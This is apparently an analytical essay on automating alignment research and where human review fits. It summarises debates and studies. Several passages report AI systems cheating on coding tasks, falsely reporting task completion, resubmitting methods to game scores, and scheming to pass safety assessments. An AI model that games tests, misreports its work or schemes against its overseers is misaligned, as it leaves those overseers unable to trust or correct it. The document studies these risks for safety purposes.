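The first row probably matters most for forecasts that use the speed-up formula. People have often stopped checking individual candidates once they had a scorer they trusted. A forecast that keeps *h* at its current value will therefore probably underestimate the pace of any kind of research with a good scorer.

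The programs that stalled should make forecasters more cautious about extrapolating. AM went from sets to prime numbers in a single run, and extrapolating from that pace would have suggested that new mathematics would soon follow. But AM ran out of good ideas while Lenat still had plenty of time to read its output. The comparison is imperfect because AM could not improve its own heuristics, whereas AI companies train a new model every few months. Still, forecasts should include some chance that automated researchers will make the easier discoveries quickly and then slow down, even if nobody has to review their work.

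Forecasters should also distinguish between when a result is confirmed and when it can be used. Mathematicians could read and build on the proof of the Kepler conjecture years before anyone was certain it was right. An AI company can likewise put an unconfirmed improvement into its next model if the benchmarks look good. When evaluation falls behind in capabilities research, the company may make more mistakes rather than slowing down.

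## Automated alignment research and where human oversight goes

Mistakes in alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, may be harder to undo than the adoption of a bad training method. An AI company can usually go back to its old training method, but a study that wrongly finds a very capable system safe could lead the company to release it and discover the error only after the system had done serious harm. AI developers nevertheless plan to have AI do much of this research while people check it.

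OpenAI announced such a plan in 2023. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) is an interview with one of the two leaders of the team responsible for it. The team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. It planned to first build a trustworthy AI researcher at about human level, then use that researcher to solve the rest of the problem.

The plan responds to a shortage of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that Anthropic has far more promising directions for alignment research than researchers to pursue them. Having those researchers check the work instead of doing it would relieve the shortage only if checking takes much less effort.

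### Leike's case that checking is easier

Leike argued that it does in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). His argument has five parts:

1. People do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need an AI system that can make more progress on alignment than they can.
2. This system can be quite limited, which makes it easier to align. It does not need internet access, a long-term memory or goals of its own.
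3. Evaluating alignment research is easier than generating it. People can leave most of the generating to AI, spend their time evaluating, and discard anything they cannot evaluate rigorously.
4. Researchers can improve the system step by step if they have a rough measure of progress, even one that will eventually stop working.
5. Language models will become good enough at reading and writing to do much of the work.

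The third premise matters most here, and Leike supports it with examples from many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and customers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers spend far less time evaluating their staff than the staff spend working.

His example from research is NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, though two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. They agreed 94% of the time about accepting the papers with the highest ratings. But agreement shows only that reviewers have similar standards, not that the papers they accept are right.

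Leike also gives exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell whether the pills work, so the market is full of bad ones. A reviewer who is afraid to run some code may find it easier to rewrite it than to find a hidden flaw. He expected people to need help from AI and cited an experiment in which an AI critic helped them find 50% more flaws in a piece of writing.

He adds that if alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else that the solution worked.

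### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had objected to an earlier version of this argument in a 2022 online discussion. He pointed out that if you search for proposals that reviewers like, you will also find proposals that fool them. Suppose that 101 of every 100,000 proposals an AI could write would convince a reviewer, and only one of the 101 is sound. An AI that keeps searching until it convinces the reviewer will deliver a bad proposal 99% of the time, even though the reviewer would reject almost every proposal it could write.

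Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied that the same counting argument would apply to proposals written by people. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but he thought doing good work would soon become easier in a long review where well-informed critics can point out flaws.

Wentworth answered that people who write proposals know how they reached their conclusions and can partly trust that process. He said they do not search for whatever persuades a reviewer. He also thought evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields define precisely what they study, which alignment research cannot yet do.

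In a later discussion, he raised the problem that a person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has overlooked an important idea, but has no similar way to confirm an AI's report that nothing is missing. Longer reviews do not obviously solve this.

### Judging the output or the process

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between judging the work itself (output-focused evaluation) and judging where it came from (process-focused evaluation). In his example, a detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because of the story and partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing such a good one. The same story would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence.

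People can use AI to help judge both an AI's output and the process that produced it. They can judge an output by having two AI systems debate its merits, or by splitting it into parts that are easier to check. They can judge the process by studying how an AI's behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another. For example, if people can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results at level 2 are some evidence that it will also do well at level 3. This evidence is much less reliable if the AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals and behaves well to avoid detection.

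Carlsmith also divides research by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | See whether a measurement improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Run experiments or check mathematics | Finding out why training on insecure code makes a model misbehave in other ways |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe |

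He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, since scientists have a good record of settling questions by experiment. Philosophers and forecasters of the distant future have a worse record, and some alignment research resembles their work. He therefore suggests automating experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with the AI's help.

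Wentworth doubted that the categories separate so neatly, because ordinary experiments also need conceptual work. He had found two estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a signalling chemical, one about ten times the other. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both numbers. He thought one experiment had measured something else. Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can check an idea once they have it, and that further experiments could test this one. That is a fair defence, but someone still has to think of the idea. Without it, an automated laboratory would keep producing precise measurements of the wrong thing.

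### Errors that more reviewing would not catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, they argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

In one scenario, each AI system in a series helps people study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. If the estimate is reassuring, the company deploys that system, which then helps to assess its successor. An overconfident assessment at any stage could lead the company to deploy a scheming system, which would then help with later assessments.

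The difficulty is that producing the assessment involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are good at it even though they cannot write down exact rules. Bowkis and colleagues identify three tasks in alignment research that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise:

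- **Interpreting proxies.** Nobody can safely test whether a very capable system would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. Researchers instead study its answers to questions about honesty, its internal workings or the behaviour of weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal.
- **Combining evidence.** Several studies may share an assumption or a method, so they may all be wrong together.
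- **Steering.** Someone has to decide which lines of research deserve more effort, and whether the research as a whole has left anything out.

People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. One reason is that training rewards research that human judges approve of. Suppose 1,000 results contain 80 errors that reviewers would notice and 20 that they would miss. If training removes 90% of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 8 noticeable errors and 20 hidden ones remain. The research has improved, but reviewers now catch only 29% of the errors instead of 80%. They might well trust it more, because they find a tenth as many mistakes.

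AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an AI might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. The volume of AI research pressures reviewers to hurry, and some arguments may eventually be too unfamiliar for people to follow. Copies of one model are also likely to share mistakes, since they have the same weights and training.

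This is different from an evaluation bottleneck, because more evaluation of the same kind might not help. If ten reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an error, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 times, but if they share a blind spot for that error, they will miss it every time. A company in that position needs better ways of judging research, and more reviewers with the same training would not provide them.

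Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement because later work exposed it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and then Einstein's 1905 theory led physicists to give up the idea. Alignment researchers could test a false belief about a dangerous system by deploying the system, but the test might be catastrophic.

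### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if every study is sound, people can combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI system is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each of the ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds against scheming by 2^10, or 1,024. The odds of scheming fall to 1 to 4,096, or a chance of about 0.02%.

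Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the chance of scheming is still 20%. The overall chance is then:

0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2%

That risk of about 2% is more than 80 times the first estimate. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong. But if people could test the theory and reduce their doubt about it from 10% to 2%, the risk would fall to about 0.4%.

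Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI to do such tasks reliably. One is to train it on similar tasks that people can mark and hope that the skill carries over, though people cannot directly confirm this on tasks they cannot mark. The other is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Debate between AI systems, one form of scalable oversight, works best when a conclusion follows from a chain of steps, because a judge can reject the whole argument by finding one bad step. It is less suited to safety assessments, which add up many uncertain pieces of evidence that may depend on one another.

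The paper is more convincing about how these failures could happen than about how often they would. It cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of attempts. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. They propose measuring the harder cases with tasks that only experts can judge. Researchers could then test whether AI assistance helps non-experts reach the right answer.

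### Is alignment research unusual?

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an online essay, argues that research is hard to evaluate in other sciences too. A company cannot train an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease by rewarding it for each cure, because every drug takes years to test. Biologists therefore rely on earlier signs of progress, as alignment researchers do. Even in capabilities research, where progress can be scored, someone has to decide which score matters. The essay concludes that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to learn how to automate research that is hard to evaluate, and that alignment research would benefit from what they learn.

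This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could train an AI to do useful alignment research, but it is less reassuring about the final safety assessment. A useless Alzheimer's drug will probably fail in a clinical trial, and its developers can then try another. But the essay accepts that it is unusually hard to tell whether alignment research will make a superintelligence safe, and that companies may not solve the problem in time.

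*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that progress in alignment research depends mainly on institutional capacity, which companies have to build. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to take place during a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when AI is capable enough to do it. That forecast assumes instead that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable.

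If that is right, better AI researchers will not help much unless an organisation is ready to use their work. For example, a company that needs nine months to recruit and train safety reviewers and agree on who can stop a release will finish too late if it starts when a six-month critical period begins. The two arguments are compatible, because companies could learn to evaluate alignment research as well as any other science and still have too few people with the authority to act on the results.

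### Ten failures with benchmarks

Anthropic has tested how well AI can do alignment research when people can measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures for which researchers already had benchmarks, and one small open model for each. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

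1. Each copy read earlier research and a shared list of results, then proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it.
2. Another copy of Claude checked that the code followed the rules and matched the paper.
3. The researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had become significantly worse.
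5. The researcher shared the result with the others and began again.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect one. If a model was honest 40% of the time and training raised this to 88%, the method closed 80% of the gap. The program combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Closing 80%, 50% and 20% of the gaps on three benchmarks gives an overall score of 43%, and failing to improve on even one benchmark gives zero.

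| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has reason to know is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Treats people differently because of their group | 60% |
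| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score both on the benchmarks the AI researchers were trying to raise and on one they had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on larger models, and almost always reduced the failure in simulated conversations of one to five turns. The results did not carry over in this way when the AI researchers had only one benchmark to improve, so the people who chose several different benchmarks for each failure contributed a good deal to the success.

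Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours developing methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The 20% figure seems to be the average for the human ideas, the best of which closed at least half the gap.

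The comparison favoured the AI researchers because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The people submitted 30 ideas in all, while the AI researchers tried about 150 methods for each failure. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to be partly due to luck. But cheap trial and error is a real advantage of automated research. Running five AI researchers for 48 hours at $4 an hour each costs about $960, excluding the chips used for training. Eight hours of one person's time costs $1,200 at the rate Anthropic paid.

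In another test, 30 runs began with a human idea and 30 with one the AI chose. The two groups did about equally well, so human steering added little once people had set the benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues found that automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the AI had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

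In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had chosen its method using the same kind of simulated conversation that was used to test the result, which probably inflated the result. The experiment still suggests that a weaker model can help align a stronger one when people can measure the problem.

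### Choosing between safety proposals

AI has done much worse at judging research before anyone carries it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a language model write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements they had discussed and felt strongly about. For a clearer test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. A stricter comparison gave 83% but covered only 50 of the pairs.

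The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Most other models were near 50%. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

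Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with people.

The labels record researchers' opinions, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. In the Stanford experiments on research ideas, reviewers' ratings of proposals poorly predicted how well the projects turned out. A model that disagrees with the experts in TASTE could therefore sometimes be right. One reader of *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But a company that wants to let its AI choose research directions would need some evidence that it chooses well, and TASTE provides very little.

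### Why the two results are compatible

Anthropic's automated researchers did not need to recognise good ideas in advance, because they could test each idea and see its score. Suppose only 2% of ideas work and an AI cannot tell which. If it can test 150, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If each test takes months and it can run only three, the chance falls to about 6%, and the ability to pick promising ideas in advance matters much more.

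This also helps explain why human ideas did not improve the automated searches. A better starting point makes little difference if an AI can test 150 methods, but it could decide the outcome of a project with time for only a few experiments.

Chen and colleagues expect some important alignment research to be of this slower kind. A failure that appears only after an AI has worked on its own for days would take many long runs to measure. Other failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. Chen and colleagues' success with ten known failures therefore does not contradict the concerns of Bowkis and colleagues about tasks that no benchmark can score.

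### How to spend 100 reviewer hours

Suppose an automated alignment programme produces 1,000 results a month, and people have 100 hours to check them. The results rely on 20 scorers, each used for 50 results. Two of the scorers reward the wrong thing. Another 50 results, spread evenly across the scorers, contain mistakes of their own that a careful reader would find. Checking a scorer takes four hours and reading a result takes two. The people in charge know none of the error rates, so they divide their time:

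| Task | Hours | What they can cover | What they find on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking tasks and scorers | 40 | 10 of the 20 scorers | One flawed scorer, affecting 50 results |
| Reading the most important results | 20 | 10 results | Half a mistake |
| Auditing a random sample | 20 | 10 results | Half a mistake, and a rough error rate |
| Judging the results together | 20 | The main shared assumptions | Depends on the assumptions |

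**Checking tasks and scorers** does the most good per hour in this example. If people spent all 100 hours reading results, they would read 50 and find 2.5 mistakes. They could instead check every scorer in 80 hours and find both flawed ones, which affect 100 results. Per hour, they would find 50 times as many affected results as they would by reading. This advantage would disappear if every result had its own scorer.

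Checking scorers does not reveal mistakes in individual results or dangers that nobody has thought to measure. People notice some loopholes only when an AI exploits them, as AlphaEvolve's users found, so they should save some of the 40 hours for after the first results arrive. Making a test stricter does not replace this work, because a strict test can still measure the wrong thing.

**Reading important results** can reveal a conclusion that does not follow from the experiment, or an experiment that tested the wrong thing. People should start with the results that would change the safety assessment most if they were wrong. In the earlier example, 20 hours is enough to read all ten papers. Reading will not reveal that a high score was lucky, but an AI can easily repeat the experiment several times to check. Reading also will not catch the errors that people are bad at noticing, and training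 may have made those a larger share of the total.

**Auditing a random sample** tells people about the results they did not choose to read. Ten results are too few to estimate the error rate well, because even if all ten were sound, the true rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Any particular result has only a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the audit is a poor way to find a rare but disastrous mistake. It is better at finding common faults. There is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten results relies on a flawed scorer, and a reader who looks at what the model did, as well as its score, may notice.

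Testing the auditors can make an audit more informative. Suppose someone plants 20 errors in other papers and the auditors find 12. If the same auditors find three errors in a real sample, the sample probably contains about five. This estimate will be too low if the real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, which is likely if AI has learned to avoid obvious errors.

**Judging the results together** is the only one of the four tasks aimed directly at the problem of ten papers that share one assumption. Reviewers would list what the results have in common, ask what would happen if each shared assumption were false, and request an experiment that does not depend on it. In the earlier example, testing the shared theory could reduce the estimated risk from 2% to 0.4%. It could also show that the theory is wrong, which would return the estimate to 20%. Twenty hours may be far too little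 for this task, and reviewers may not question an assumption they hold themselves. Including people from other fields and paying someone to argue that the system is dangerous would make reviewers less likely to miss such an assumption.

The best way to divide human time depends on the research. For failures like the ten in Anthropic's study, people should spend most of their time choosing and checking benchmarks. Conceptual research has no reliable scorers to check, so people should spend that time reading arguments and judging how they fit together.

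Carlsmith points out that people can review automated research while it continues and step in only when they find a problem, so checking does not have to slow it down. In the example, the AI researchers could keep working during the first 80 hours of checking, though they might have to redo any work that relied on a flawed scorer. The decision to deploy the next system would have to wait for the last 20 hours of checking.
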